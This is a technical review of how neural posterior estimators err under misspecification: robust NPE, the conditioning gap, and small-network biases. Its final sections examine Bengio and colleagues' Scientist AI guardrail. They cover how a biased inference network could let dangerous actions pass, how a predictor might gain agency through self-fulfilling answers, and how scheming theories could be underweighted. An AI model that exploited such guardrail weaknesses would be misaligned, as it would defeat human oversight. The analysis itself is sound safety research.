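Robust summaries lost almost no accuracy on clean data and gave the lowest errors on contaminated data. RNPE used the summaries that plain NPE had learned, which may not separate sound features from corrupted ones as well as the hand-made summaries Ward and colleagues used. Huang and colleagues also chose λ using an extra dataset simulated at the true parameters. A real user doesn't know those parameters, so the table probably somewhat overstates how well robust summaries perform.

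The method assumes that inference from the features the simulator can match will give the right parameter. The weighings show how this can fail. The penalty would discourage the network from using the variance, but the simulator can match a mean of 0.95, so a network that keeps only the mean returns 0.94 ± 0.10 again. A network that kept only the median, about 0.64, would return roughly 0.63 ± 0.12, with the truth about one standard deviation away. The simulator can match this median too, so the penalty does not favour it over the mean. The NPE loss favours the mean because it is more informative when the readings are clean.

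Because training uses the observed data, the network no longer works for arbitrary new observations. Huang and colleagues tried to recover some of this ability to handle new data by training against data with 20% contamination and testing on data with 10%. In a model with ten unknowns, the distance between predicted and observed data fell from 0.26 for plain NPE to 0.18 at the best penalty.

### When the prior is wrong

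Huang and colleagues and Mishra and colleagues report apparently opposite results for a bad prior. In Huang and colleagues' Ricker example, the true value of 25 was rare under the prior, and robust summaries gave a posterior around it while NPE and RNPE missed it. But in the two-dimensional version of Mishra and colleagues' Gaussian model, an MMD penalty of this kind failed, as did training on noisy simulations and the related method of training the summaries to fool a classifier. The errors grew as the observation moved away from the prior.

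Huang and colleagues scored against the true parameter and Mishra and colleagues against the exact posterior, but this doesn't explain their different results, because the Ricker data are informative enough that the two targets nearly coincide. A better explanation is that a bad prior makes the informative feature of the data look unusual. If the true θ is 11, a reading near 11 is good evidence, and a summary network that makes it resemble an ordinary reading discards that evidence. The Ricker value was less extreme, Huang and colleagues had tuned λ for the model, and their evidence on bad priors is a single example.

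A user therefore needs some idea of what is wrong before choosing a repair. Self-consistency training is the better repair if the sensor works and θ is unexpectedly large, but if the sensor is faulty, it exactly reproduces the fault's effect on the posterior.

### Shifting the summaries of a neural likelihood

Kelly, Nott and colleagues (2023), in *Misspecification-robust Sequential Neural Likelihood for Simulation-based Inference*, apply the idea of an error model to networks that learn the likelihood. They give each summary an adjustment γ and infer all the adjustments, Γ, together with the parameters:

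posterior of (θ, Γ) ∝ q(observed summaries − Γ | θ) p(θ) p(Γ)

Each adjustment γ has a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and fairly heavy tails. Its scale is 0.3 times the summary's distance from the simulated average, measured in standard deviations, so the prior allows larger adjustments to more unusual summaries. The program draws parameters and adjustments by MCMC, runs the simulator at those parameters, retrains the likelihood network on all simulations so far, and repeats. If the posterior for an adjustment moves away from zero, the simulator cannot match that summary.

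In one test, the model assumes 100 readings with variance 1, but a fifth of the real readings have a standard deviation of 2.5. The summaries are the sample mean and variance. The ordinary method put very little density near the true value, while the adjusted method put high density around it and correctly identified the variance as the summary the model could not match. Unlike the faulty scale in the weighing example, this contamination is symmetric, so the sample mean stays centred on the true value.

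The adjusted posteriors were still overconfident over repeated datasets in this test. A likely reason is that the sample mean varies more than the assumed model allows, which also made the nominal posterior too narrow in the earlier Gaussian experiment. Removing the bad summary prevents wild extrapolation but gives the network no information about how noisy the remaining summary is.

In another test, the data came from a stochastic-volatility model and the assumed model was a moving average, so no true parameter existed. The adjusted posterior centred on the pseudo-true value of zero, defined here as the value whose expected summaries are closest to the real ones, but it was too wide. The run took about 20 minutes, compared with 10 for the ordinary method. Kelly and colleagues report that the adjustment had minimal effect on coverage in the Gaussian example when the simulator was correct.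 The simulations concentrate on one observation, so the user has to repeat the procedure for each new one.

### Concentrating the simulations first

The error models above do not help if a broad prior has filled the training set with useless simulations. Kelly and colleagues (2026) therefore add a preconditioning step before RNPE. They use a pilot run, which takes little compute, to find simulations near the observed summaries. They then train NPE mainly on those simulations, and the denoising step corrects the observation.

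The pilot can be a coarse run of ABC or a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees trained to predict the parameters from the summaries. Each tree sorts the simulations into groups called leaves. A simulation gets weight from every tree that puts it in the same leaf as the observation, and more weight if the leaf contains few simulations. Using a random forest avoids choosing a distance and a tolerance, and summaries that don't help predict the parameters have little influence on the trees.

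The method assumes that the pilot finds the right region even though the simulator is wrong, but a badly corrupted summary could pull an ABC pilot towards the wrong parameters. Kelly and colleagues report better accuracy, calibration and predictions than standard methods in two synthetic examples and one real one. But even with a correct simulator, the network is reliable only near one observation, like the narrowly trained network of Papamakarios and Murray.

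### Changing the update rule

Generalized Bayesian inference gives up the usual posterior as a target. As Kelly and colleagues describe it in their 2023 paper, it replaces the likelihood with a loss ℓ that measures how badly a parameter value fits the data:

generalized posterior ∝ p(θ) exp(−w × ℓ(x, θ))

If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood and w = 1, this is Bayes' rule. A smaller w tempers the likelihood, so each reading counts for less. With w = 0.1, the 100 contaminated weighings count as ten, and the posterior becomes 0.86 ± 0.30. The true value of 0.5 is now 1.2 standard deviations from the centre instead of more than four. But the centre has hardly moved, and on clean readings the same setting would make the posterior about three times as wide as it should be.

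Changing the loss can move the centre of the posterior. If the loss sums absolute errors instead of squared ones and the data get enough weight, the posterior centres near the median of 0.64. Gao and colleagues (2023) amortized this kind of rule by training a regression network to predict the expected distance between the observed data and simulations at a given θ. MCMC can then sample from the resulting posterior without running the simulator again. The user has to choose both the distance and the weight w, and the intervals have their stated coverage only if the user has calibrated w for that purpose.

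### A wrong model of the error

One objection to these repairs is that they replace one doubtful model with another. An error distribution, a penalty on summaries and a tempered loss all depend on assumptions about what went wrong, and those assumptions can also be wrong.

Ward and colleagues concede that their error model was wrong in every one of their tasks, yet RNPE put more probability on the true parameters than plain NPE did. The task with ten noisy measurements is a fair test of a wrong error model, because the real errors affected every measurement, whereas under the error model, about half of the summaries should be nearly exact. RNPE's error of 0.70 was still close to the 0.67 possible with the real noise variance. Plain NPE also has an error model, in which the error is exactly zero. When that assumption is badly wrong, a broad and roughly suitable alternative can easily do better.

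This answer works for errors that leave a visible mismatch, but it is weaker when the data don't show which summary is wrong. If the laboratory used both the mean (0.95) and the median (0.64) of its weighings, the model could match either one but not both. Ward and colleagues call this problem "indeterminacy". Their method can show that at least one of the two summaries is wrong, but not which. If the laboratory knew that scales sometimes give readings that are much too high, it would know to trust the median.

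No general error model can help much when a fault looks like an ordinary change in the parameters. For the tumours with dead cores, RNPE's estimate of cancer cells per centre was still worse than always reporting the prior mean. In such cases the user has to add the fault to the simulator, here by simulating tissue death, or collect a measurement that distinguishes the fault from a change in the parameters.

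## Which errors are systematic and which are not

A user who knew the direction of a network's error could easily correct the output. This works only for systematic errors, which recur in the same direction after retraining and which the user can predict from the input.

### Bias and spread

To test for this, train the network several times, each time from new random weights and on new simulations, and give every copy the same observation. The average error of the copies is the bias, and the standard deviation of their answers is the spread. Suppose the exact posterior mean is 5 and a researcher trains each of two network designs five times:

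| | Posterior means from five runs | Bias | Standard deviation | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | −3 | 0.16 | 3.0 |
| Design B | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The typical error is almost the same size in both designs, so a study that reported only the last column would not show the difference. Averaging the five answers corrects the error in design B but not in design A. However, if each of design B's posteriors has the correct standard deviation of 0.71, pooling them produces a posterior with a standard deviation of 2.9, about four times too wide.

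Five runs are enough to show a large bias in design A but not to rule one out in design B. The 95% confidence interval for the bias is −3.2 to −2.8 in design A and −3.9 to 3.9 in design B, so design B's bias could be as large as design A's. Narrowing design B's interval to ±0.5 around the estimate would take about 150 runs.

Training each copy of the network on new simulations also matters, because copies trained on the same set share errors caused by its chance features, and those shared errors look like a bias of the method.

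A recurring error is useful only if a user can predict it at other observations. The sensor network that clips its mean at 2 has errors of −2, −3 and −4 at readings of 8, 10 and 12. A straight line through those errors correctly predicts −5 at a reading of 14. To fit such a line, the user needs exact posteriors at a few unfamiliar observations, and therefore usually a likelihood, whereas measuring the spread requires only the networks.

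### Retrained networks on unfamiliar data

There is little published evidence of this kind. Cannon and colleagues came closest to running the test with their Gaussian task, where every retrained network lost accuracy but no single network's error was predictable. A user could have predicted that the error would be large but not its direction, as with design B. However, they describe this pattern in words without reporting bias and spread separately, so a large spread could hide a moderate bias.

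The ensembles' mixed results don't show whether the errors are systematic. If retrained networks scatter around the right answer, pooling enough of them should cover it. Where pooling failed, the networks may have shared a bias, or there may have been too few of them for any to land near the right answer.

Cannon and colleagues left sequential methods out of the comparison because they can reinforce their own early errors. An error that starts by chance can therefore persist for the rest of a run, although another run might err in the opposite direction.

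The errors may scatter because training does not determine their sign. In the weighing example, suppose each unit of extra sample variance changes the network's estimate by c, an error that training barely penalizes. Suppose also that c averages zero across retrained networks, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At the contaminated variance of 2.8, the estimates would then have no bias across networks and a standard deviation of 0.09, nearly as large as the exact posterior's 0.10. At a variance of 11, the standard deviation of the estimates would be 0.5.

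The error at a reading of 10, by contrast, is systematic. In the simulated readings, a larger reading means a larger θ, but a saturating output stops the estimate from rising far enough, so every network of that design underestimates θ. The drift towards a constant output that Kang and colleagues found in image and text networks would also be systematic, since the answer is always too close to the average one. Whether an error is systematic can therefore depend on how the observation is unusual as well as on the network.

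### An error built into the objective

We can find the direction of some errors without retraining, because the optimum of the training objective is itself wrong. Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021) derive one such error, which they call the conditioning gap, in *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*.

A systematic error arises in variational autoencoders for sequences, such as video or the path of a drone. The hidden state z at each moment affects later observations, so the exact posterior for z depends on the whole sequence. Many designs nevertheless give the network only the observations up to that moment. This saves computation and imitates a Bayesian filter, which estimates the current state from past data. A controller needs such a filter because it has no future observations.

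Write C for the data the network receives and M for the data it doesn't. All sequences with the same C must share one output q(z | C), whatever M turns out to be. For a given C, training therefore minimizes

average over M of KL(q(z | C) ‖ p(z | C, M))

Writing out the divergence gives

average over z drawn from q of [log q(z | C) − average over M of log p(z | C, M)]

Now define a new distribution from the inner average:

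w(z) = exp(average over M of log p(z | C, M)) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes w integrate to 1. Substituting it turns the objective into

KL(q ‖ w) − log Z

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the best possible output is w. If M has two equally likely values, w is the geometric mean of the two full posteriors, rescaled to integrate to 1. Bayer and colleagues loosely call it a product of posteriors. Given only C, the correct posterior is p(z | C), a mixture that takes the ordinary average of the two full posteriors.

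Suppose a car reaches a fork and the next camera frame will show which road it took. Given that frame, the posterior for the car's position is N(−2, 0.25) if it went left and N(2, 0.25) if it went right. Before the frame arrives, the correct posterior has two peaks, with half the probability on each road. The optimum w is N(0, 0.25), which puts the car between the roads. Its 95% interval runs from −0.98 to 0.98, where the correct posterior has only 2% of its probability.

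The correct answer, the mixture, scores worse on the objective than the wrong answer, w. Its average divergence is 15.3 nats, compared with 8 for w, because KL(q ‖ p) heavily penalizes probability on the right-hand road whenever the car went left. A larger network or a more flexible family would only reproduce w more accurately. The average divergence that remains is the conditioning gap, which adds to the approximation and amortization gaps.

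### Why the output is too narrow

When the full posteriors are Gaussian and there is one unknown, w is never wider than the correct mixture. The variance of w is the harmonic mean of the full posteriors' variances, while the variance of the mixture is the arithmetic mean of those variances plus the variance of the posteriors' centres. A harmonic mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, so w is narrower unless all the full posteriors coincide. At the fork, the standard deviation is 0.5 for w and 2.06 for the mixture.

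Bayer and colleagues illustrate the effect with a network that receives no data. The hidden variable z has an N(0, 1) prior, x is normal with mean az and variance 0.1, and the real data follow N(0, 1). Setting a² = 0.9 reproduces the data distribution exactly, and every full posterior then has a variance of 0.1. A network without data should return the prior, which has a variance of 1.

They give the variance of w as 1/(100a² + 1), or 0.011, and say this is much smaller than the variance of the full posteriors. This appears to be a mistake, because averaging the log posteriors gives 1/(10a² + 1), or 0.1, the same variance as each full posterior. The printed formula would be correct if 0.1 were the standard deviation of the noise. Their conclusion still holds, since the network's standard deviation is less than a third of what it should be.

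The decoder also gets worse. Bayer and colleagues point out that a² = 0.9 no longer maximizes the ELBO once the network has to give the same answer for different data points. With the corrected variance, the highest ELBO for a given a is a constant minus ½ log(10a² + 1), which is greatest at a = 0. The trained model would not use z and would generate data with a variance of 0.1 instead of 1. This resembles the posterior collapse seen in text models, but here the cause is withholding the data.

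The gap disappears when M contains no information about z beyond what C already provides. This happens when the state evolves deterministically, or when the current observation reveals the state completely. Bayer and colleagues suspect that such cases are overrepresented in the data sets of earlier studies, several of which found little benefit from showing the network the whole sequence.

A network trained by the variational route that loses information about its input can become confident in an answer that no full posterior supports. Neural posterior estimation doesn't have this problem. Its loss is minimized by the mixture p(z | C), where C is the information the network keeps, so a network that loses information should become less certain.

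### Three tests of the conditioning gap

Bayer and colleagues trained sequence models on drone flights, handwritten digits read one row of pixels at a time, and car speeds at one location on a Seattle motorway. A fully conditioned network received the whole sequence, while a partially conditioned one received only the data so far. A semi-conditioned network also received only the data so far, except that it could look ahead seven steps when estimating the first state. The table gives the ELBO (higher is better) on test data for the drone and traffic models and the reported ELBO for the digits.

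| | Partial | Semi | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flights | not tested | 2.13 | 2.41 |
| Digits, row by row | −98.99 | not tested | −88.45 |
| Traffic speed | −2.97 | −2.75 | −2.78 |

The difference was largest for the digits, at 10.5 nats. The first rows of a 3, an 8 and a 9 can look alike, so later rows carry much information about the state. When a classifier sorted 10,000 images generated by each model, the digit frequencies diverged from uniform by 0.098 for the partially conditioned model and 0.015 for the fully conditioned one, compared with 0.002 for the real data. On the traffic data, a model that looked a short way ahead matched the fully conditioned model on test data, perhaps because looking ahead gave it a good estimate of the initial state.

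A lower ELBO could come from a worse inference network, a worse decoder or both. To test the decoder alone, the researchers replaced each inference network with a particle filter, a sampling method that tracks the state from past observations, and then had the model predict the rest of the sequence. The fully conditioned drone model gave higher density to the true final position in almost all the cases they plot. The partially conditioned traffic model's predictions were too concentrated, while the semi-conditioned model's were too spread out.

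These experiments support the claim that withholding data makes the learned model worse, but they don't directly measure the width of the posteriors. The reported averages are over repeated draws from trained models, not over repeated training runs. The argument that the error is systematic therefore depends mainly on the derivation.

### Small networks and frequent questions

A network that receives all the relevant data can still have a predictable bias if it is too small for its task. *A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) proposes that such a bias explains why people give too little weight to prior probabilities in some experiments (base rate neglect) and too little weight to the evidence in others. Dasgupta's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines* (2019), describes the networks and experiments in detail.

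The typical problem involves two urns with known mixtures of red and blue balls. Someone picks an urn with known probabilities, draws some balls from it, and asks which urn they came from. In log-odds, the logarithm of one urn's probability divided by the other's, Bayes' rule is a sum:

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + evidence log-odds

Researchers fit people's answers with a weight on each term. Exact inference gives both weights the value 1, and a lower weight means under-reaction.

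Dasgupta trained a network with one hidden layer to answer such questions. The network took the prior, the contents of the urns and the balls drawn as inputs, and output the probability of each urn. Training minimized KL(q ‖ p) averaged over a chosen distribution of questions. This required only the joint probability of hypothesis and data, so nobody had to supply the correct answers.

With two hidden units, the network under-reacted to the evidence, especially when the sample was large or the urns were very different. Human subjects in 15 earlier experiments showed the same pattern. The network gave almost the same answer to every question whose correct log-odds lay beyond 5 on one side (log-odds of 5 correspond to a probability of 99.3%). Two units can't represent every distinction, so the network gave different questions the same answer and was least accurate on the most extreme ones.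 With eight hidden units, the answers were nearly exact, and base rate neglect mostly disappeared.

The distribution of training questions determines which information a small network ignores. Suppose, for simplicity, that a network can use only one of the two terms in the sum, that the terms vary independently around zero, and that training minimizes squared error in log-odds. If the prior term has a standard deviation of 2 over the training questions and the evidence term has one of 0.5, dropping the evidence adds 0.25 to the average squared error, while dropping the prior adds 4. The trained network will therefore under-react to evidence. If the two standard deviations were swapped, it would neglect base rates instead.

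Dasgupta found the same dependence in the urn network. When 90% of training questions had almost equal numbers of red and blue balls, which give little evidence about the urn, nearly all of a two-unit network's answers fell between log-odds of −1 and 1. For a question whose correct answer was 99.3%, the network then answered about 73% at most.

### The same test on people and networks

To test whether experience changes people's errors in the same way, Dasgupta and her co-workers recruited 201 people online. In eight blocks of ten questions about wheels and urns, one group saw strong priors (0.7 to 0.9) with weak evidence, and the other saw weak priors with strong evidence. Both groups then answered the same kinds of test questions. The researchers also trained 20 networks in each condition on the questions the subjects had seen. The table gives the fitted weights on the test questions.

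| | After strong priors | After strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People, weight on the prior | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| People, weight on the evidence | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Networks, weight on the prior | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Networks, weight on the evidence | 0.21 | 0.71 |

Both people and networks later gave more weight to whichever source, the prior or the evidence, had been more informative during training. The change in the networks was in the same direction as in people, but about five times as large for the prior and twice as large for the evidence. These results support the theory's account of the direction of the change more than they support its particular network as a model of people.

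The results also bear on the retraining test, because they average over 20 separately trained networks with different training questions and random starts. When test questions had strong evidence and training had offered only weak evidence, or the reverse, the networks' average error moved in the predicted direction. This establishes a bias, but the thesis does not report how much the individual networks varied.

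An input that never varies during training may have no effect on a network's answer, however important it is. In a well-known problem, 15% of a city's taxis are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies a taxi as green. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it was green is 41%. If 85% of taxis were green, it would be 96%. In Dasgupta's simulation, networks trained on only one of these base rates gave the same answer for both. Networks trained on both gave different answers, but the difference was smaller than it should have been. People also tend to use base rates more when each person sees several of them.

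The effect extends to continuous unknowns. In an experiment with 117 people, each slot machine paid out around its own average. These averages varied little between machines for one group and a lot for the other. The second group changed its predictions more after a payout, even where an ideal Bayesian calculation called for the same change in both groups. A two-unit network that returned a Gaussian posterior also showed this difference, but unlike the people's response, its response levelled off for large changes.

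A network's answers can vary little and still be heavily biased. Dasgupta trained a network on questions whose correct answers were mostly close to 0% or 100%. Its answers were pulled towards 50%, with a slope of 0.54 against the correct probabilities. Their variance was lowest near the extremes, where the bias was greatest. She interprets this as a trade-off between bias and variance. If retrained networks behave similarly, their answers will differ least on some of the questions they get most wrong.

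How far this carries over to scientific networks, which can have millions of weights, depends on a network's capacity relative to the difficulty of its task. In the urn problems, eight hidden units were enough to remove most of the bias. When a network still has to sacrifice accuracy somewhere, the training distribution indicates where. But for an observation far outside that distribution, the frequency of training questions no longer determines the direction of the error.

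Even a modest change in the questions can make answers unreliable. In another simulation by Dasgupta, networks' answers correlated with the correct ones at 0.78 when the test questions came from the training distribution, and at 0.14 when the typical answers differed from those in training. A low correlation could come from a strong pull towards familiar answers or from random scatter, so this result doesn't settle whether the larger errors were systematic.

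### Incoherent answers can be predictable

Kühmichel and colleagues warn that a network's output on unfamiliar data may not be a coherent Bayesian update for the model. They trace such outputs to the training distribution and the network's inductive biases, meaning the kinds of function it tends to learn. Both can produce errors that recur, so the errors may still follow a pattern, but Kühmichel and colleagues report no experiment on this point.

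The conditioning gap shows that an incoherent answer can be completely predictable. At the fork, a formula gives the answer, N(0, 0.25), in advance. Bayes' rule applied to the model would never produce this answer, which is neither the posterior given the past frames nor the posterior given all the frames.

The warning needs the words "for the model" because every output is a coherent update for some model. Multiplying a network's q(θ | x) by any distribution over x gives a joint distribution whose exact posterior is q. For example, a network that returns N(0, 0.1) for every observation performs exact inference under a prior of N(0, 0.1) and data that carry no information about θ. Such a model exists even for a network with random errors, so it is of interest only if it is simple enough to predict the network's answers at new observations. An implied scoring rule would have to meet the same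 condition.

The Gaussian results of Cannon and colleagues most closely match the warning as it is usually read. Retraining changed the error unpredictably, even though the observation and the assumed model, and therefore the correct posterior, stayed the same. The direction of the urn networks' errors followed from their training questions, but every test question was still a valid urn problem with an answer under the assumed model. Their regular errors are therefore weak evidence about errors on data that no setting of a simulator could produce.

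## Whether the errors amount to a drifting internal criterion

To learn whether errors on unfamiliar data follow a rule, a researcher has to look beyond their size and ask which hypotheses the network favours. The implied discrepancy shows this:

D(θ, x) = log q(θ | x) − log p(θ) − log p(x | θ)

If q is the nominal posterior, D equals −log p(x) at every θ, which is the self-consistency identity with its sign reversed. Otherwise D varies with θ, and hypotheses with higher D get more probability relative to Bayes' rule. Only the variation in D across θ matters, because adding a constant to D changes nothing.

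For the sensor network that clips its mean at 2, readings above 4 give

D = (4 − x)θ + a constant

The slope is −2 at a reading of 6 and −6 at a reading of 10. A negative slope means the network gives too much weight to small values of θ. Multiplying the slope by the posterior variance of 1/2 gives the error in the mean, which is −1 at 6 and −3 at 10.

### What the shape of D shows

Suppose a network has learned the right likelihood but the wrong prior, π(θ). Then D is log π(θ) − log p(θ) plus a constant, and its shape is the same at every reading. For example, if the network were trained on sensors with an N(−2, 1) prior, D would have a slope of −2 everywhere.

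If D is a multiple of the log-likelihood, the network performs a tempered update, in which each reading counts for more or less than it should. The Fisher-information penalty produces such an update in the sensor model. With a penalty weight of 1, the network returns N(x/4, 3/4), the posterior that results from raising the likelihood to the power 1/3, so D is −2/3 times the log-likelihood, plus a constant. In the extreme case, the power is zero and the network returns the prior for every reading.

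A shape that changes from one training run to the next is noise. In the weighing example, the retrained networks' irrelevant response to the sample variance moved their estimates up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.09 grams. The exact posterior has a variance of about 0.01, so D would typically have a slope of about 9 per gram. The slope would be equally likely to be positive or negative, and would average zero over many runs.

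A network can drift from the nominal posterior, as Kühmichel and colleagues warn, without any change in its underlying rule. The clipped network's slope triples between readings of 6 and 10, but the network follows the same rule at both, scoring hypotheses as if the reading were 4. The rule can also change if the training data change, as it did for Dasgupta's urn networks.

### Telling rules apart

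Suppose a researcher has tested the clipped network at only one unfamiliar reading, 6, where it returns N(2, 0.5). The table shows three rules and what each predicts at other readings. Each rule's constant is chosen to give a mean of 2 at a reading of 6.

| | Reading of 2 | Reading of 6 | Reading of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed prior, N(−2, 1) | N(0, 0.5) | N(2, 0.5) | N(4, 0.5) |
| Likelihood raised to the power 1/2 | N(0.67, 0.67) | N(2, 0.67) | N(3.33, 0.67) |
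| Readings above 4 count as 4 | N(1, 0.5) | N(2, 0.5) | N(2, 0.5) |
| The network's actual output | N(1, 0.5) | N(2, 0.5) | N(2, 0.5) |

The tempered likelihood gives too large a variance even at 6. The changed prior fits perfectly at 6 but fails at 2 and 10. At a single observation, D is just a function of θ, so some changed prior can reproduce almost any output. Matching the clipped network at all three readings would require the original prior at 2, N(−2, 1) at 6 and N(−6, 1) at 10, but a prior cannot depend on the data.

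This freedom leads to the more general objection that any output can be rewritten as a score. Ranking hypotheses by log p(θ) + log p(x | θ) + D(θ, x) reproduces every network, including one that returns random numbers, because D is defined as whatever part of the output Bayes' rule doesn't account for. Saying that a network follows an internal criterion is therefore informative only if the criterion could have turned out to be wrong.

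A rule counts as an internal criterion only if it is compact, still holds when the network is retrained, and predicts the output on new observations better than the nominal posterior does. The clipping rule "readings above 4 count as 4" has only one constant, and a researcher who inferred it from the output at a reading of 6 could use it to predict the output at 10 or 50. A list of the measured slopes of D isn't compact, because it needs a constant for every observation tested, and it can't be used to predict the output on a new one. Whether the clipping rule is stable depends on its cause. If the architecture limits the output to 2, every retrained network will clip there. If the limit depends on the random starting weights, the constant will vary, and the rule may too.

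### The experiment this calls for

Three experiments contain parts of such a test. Mishra and colleagues had an exact likelihood, networks with computable densities, ten retrained copies and observations at increasing distances from the training data. Their self-consistency loss is the variance of D over θ, so it measures the size of the discrepancy but not its shape as a function of θ. Cannon and colleagues tested retrained networks on unfamiliar data. Dasgupta fitted a compact rule, but only to answers on valid urn problems. None of the three specifies a scoring rule and then tests it on retrained networks with data from outside the simulator's range.

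The full experiment would take little compute. A researcher could take a model with a known likelihood, such as the ten-dimensional version of the sensor model, and train 40 networks, each from a new random start and on new simulations. The test observations would range from ordinary to impossible under the simulator. For each network and observation, the researcher would compute D at draws from both q and the nominal posterior, because draws from q alone would miss any region the network leaves out.

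A test would use half of the networks and half of the observations to choose a rule from a short list written in advance and to set its constants. The rule would then have to predict the outputs of the remaining networks on the remaining observations. The natural score is the KL divergence between the predicted and actual outputs, which in the sensor example is the squared difference between their means.

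Suppose that at a reading of 10, where the nominal posterior has a mean of 5, the held-out networks return means that average 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The nominal posterior differs from their outputs by about 9 nats on average, while a rule that predicts 2 differs by 0.04. Now suppose that the means scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of 3. The nominal posterior again differs by 9 nats on average, but no rule that depends only on the reading does better. The networks are equally inaccurate in both cases, but only the first group follows a criterion. Real results could easily fall in between, with a rule explaining part of the error and the rest being noise.

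Simulators without a computable likelihood are a poor place to start. If a second network has to estimate the likelihood, a regular pattern in D could come from either network.

### A built-in bias and a score used for search

Even a criterion that passes every test may only summarize what the network does. The sensor network computes a mean in a single pass, without comparing values of θ, and a saturating output unit caps that mean at 2. "As if the reading were 4" accurately describes the result, but the network need not represent 4 internally or score any hypothesis.

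A different system could use the same rule to search, by proposing values of θ, computing log p(θ) + log p(4 | θ) for each, and moving towards those with higher scores. An MCMC program whose input routine replaced every reading above 4 with 4 would do this, and it would also return N(2, 1/2). D would be the same for the program and the network, because it depends only on their outputs.

Evidence of search therefore has to come from changing the computation. If the MCMC program stops after a few steps, its answer depends on where it started, and with more steps the answer approaches N(2, 1/2). A single-pass network can't be run for more steps. If extra computation moved a system's answers further from the posterior and closer to those that some score ranks highest, that would be good evidence that the system was searching with that score.

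A researcher could also block the preferred answer. If the program cannot consider values of θ between 1 and 3, it chooses the best remaining values, just outside that range, without retraining. A fixed bias can hardly explain how a system finds the next-best hypothesis under the same score in situations its training never covered. Researchers would have more direct evidence if they found internal quantities that track the scores of rejected hypotheses and showed that changing one makes the system choose the corresponding hypothesis.

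A program can search without having a goal in the outside world. The MCMC program searches over hypotheses, but its score does not depend on what happens after someone reads the answer. A system would be steering events only if its score depended on the effects of its output.

### Approximate inference in the Scientist AI proposal

These distinctions matter for an AI safety proposal that relies on networks to approximate posteriors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. Its world model would generate causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and its inference machine, a neural network, would answer questions by averaging over those theories.

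One intended use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail on other AI systems. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and allow the action only if that probability was low enough. If the inference machine followed a scoring rule that favoured harmless explanations, the guardrail would let through a particular kind of dangerous action.

Bengio and colleagues chose a neural network because exact inference is impossible at this scale. To infer from wet grass that it rained, a reasoner must add up every other explanation, including snow, sleet and sprinklers, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. MCMC can be slow and has trouble moving between separate peaks. The network would train on examples generated by the world model, with objectives whose only optimum is the correct probability. More computing power should therefore bring its answers closer to the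 posterior without more real data.

They acknowledge that a finite network can miss whole peaks of the distribution or get their shape slightly wrong. They would estimate the remaining error and use a stricter safety threshold where that error is large. They also favour training methods such as GFlowNets, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a score. These methods can train the network on any configuration the developer chooses, including ones where the approximation is known to be poor. This helps in the same way as the self-consistency loss, but only for the configurations that training visits.

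Bengio and colleagues expect their proposed system to depart from the posterior in one way. To rank theories, the world model needs the likelihood of the data under each one, which the inference machine has to estimate. They expect the machine to underestimate this likelihood for theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out. The system would then rank chemistry above quantum physics for large molecules, even though quantum physics is more accurate in principle. If θ stands for a theory, D would fall as the computation needed for inference rises. A researcher could test this compact rule by comparing theories that fit the data equally well but need different amounts of computation.

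They regard this bias as useful, partly because it would count against theories with hidden agendas. A theory that contained a scheming agent would need a longer description, and each extra bit halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Working out the agent's plans would also use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. But the same bias would count against a true theory in which a person or AI system really was scheming, which is the situation a guardrail most needs to detect.

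Bengio and colleagues also suggest spending extra time on each question to search for explanations that reduce the uncertainty, because a network's immediate answers can be incoherent. This search can magnify errors in the network that scores the explanations. Suppose 1,000 explanations are equally good and the network's errors in their log scores are independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1 nat. The highest-scoring explanation will be overrated by about 3.2 nats on average, a factor of about 25. Sampling explanations in proportion to their estimated probability reduces the average error to about 1 nat.

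### How agency might enter

A system that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an AI trained to maximize its long-term accuracy, which might become more accurate by making the world more predictable. A prediction can also come true because it was announced. If several answers would each come true this way, accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to give.

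Their main defence is to keep the training objective separate from the real world. The network would train on a fixed dataset and adjust only its own weights, with no reward for what happens after it answers. It would keep no memory between questions, and users could ask what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. They also stress that every question should have exactly one correct probability, because any freedom to choose between answers could allow hidden influence. They say this freedom arises in questions that assume something impossible, where conditional probability is undefined.

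Finite training also leaves the network's answers largely unconstrained on questions that are possible but as rare as a sensor reading of 10, so the uniqueness of the optimum is a weak safeguard there. In the examples so far, the architecture and the random starting weights determined those answers, and the lack of constraint does not imply that a hidden agent would determine them.

### The argument from rarity

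In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address imperfect training by asking how likely training is to produce a dangerous network before it reaches the posterior. Their guardrail withholds an answer if the network predicts that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. A network is dangerous if, even with this guardrail in place, its answers would raise the log-odds of the harm above an overall limit.

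They group networks into bands with similar training loss and prove that

probability of a dangerous network ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. The proof takes a few lines if we assume C is finite, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small.

The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In one illustration, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, and the guardrail has to misjudge 100 responses for each user. If 1% of networks made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. According to the paper, the theorem does not assume independence, and the figure is only illustrative.

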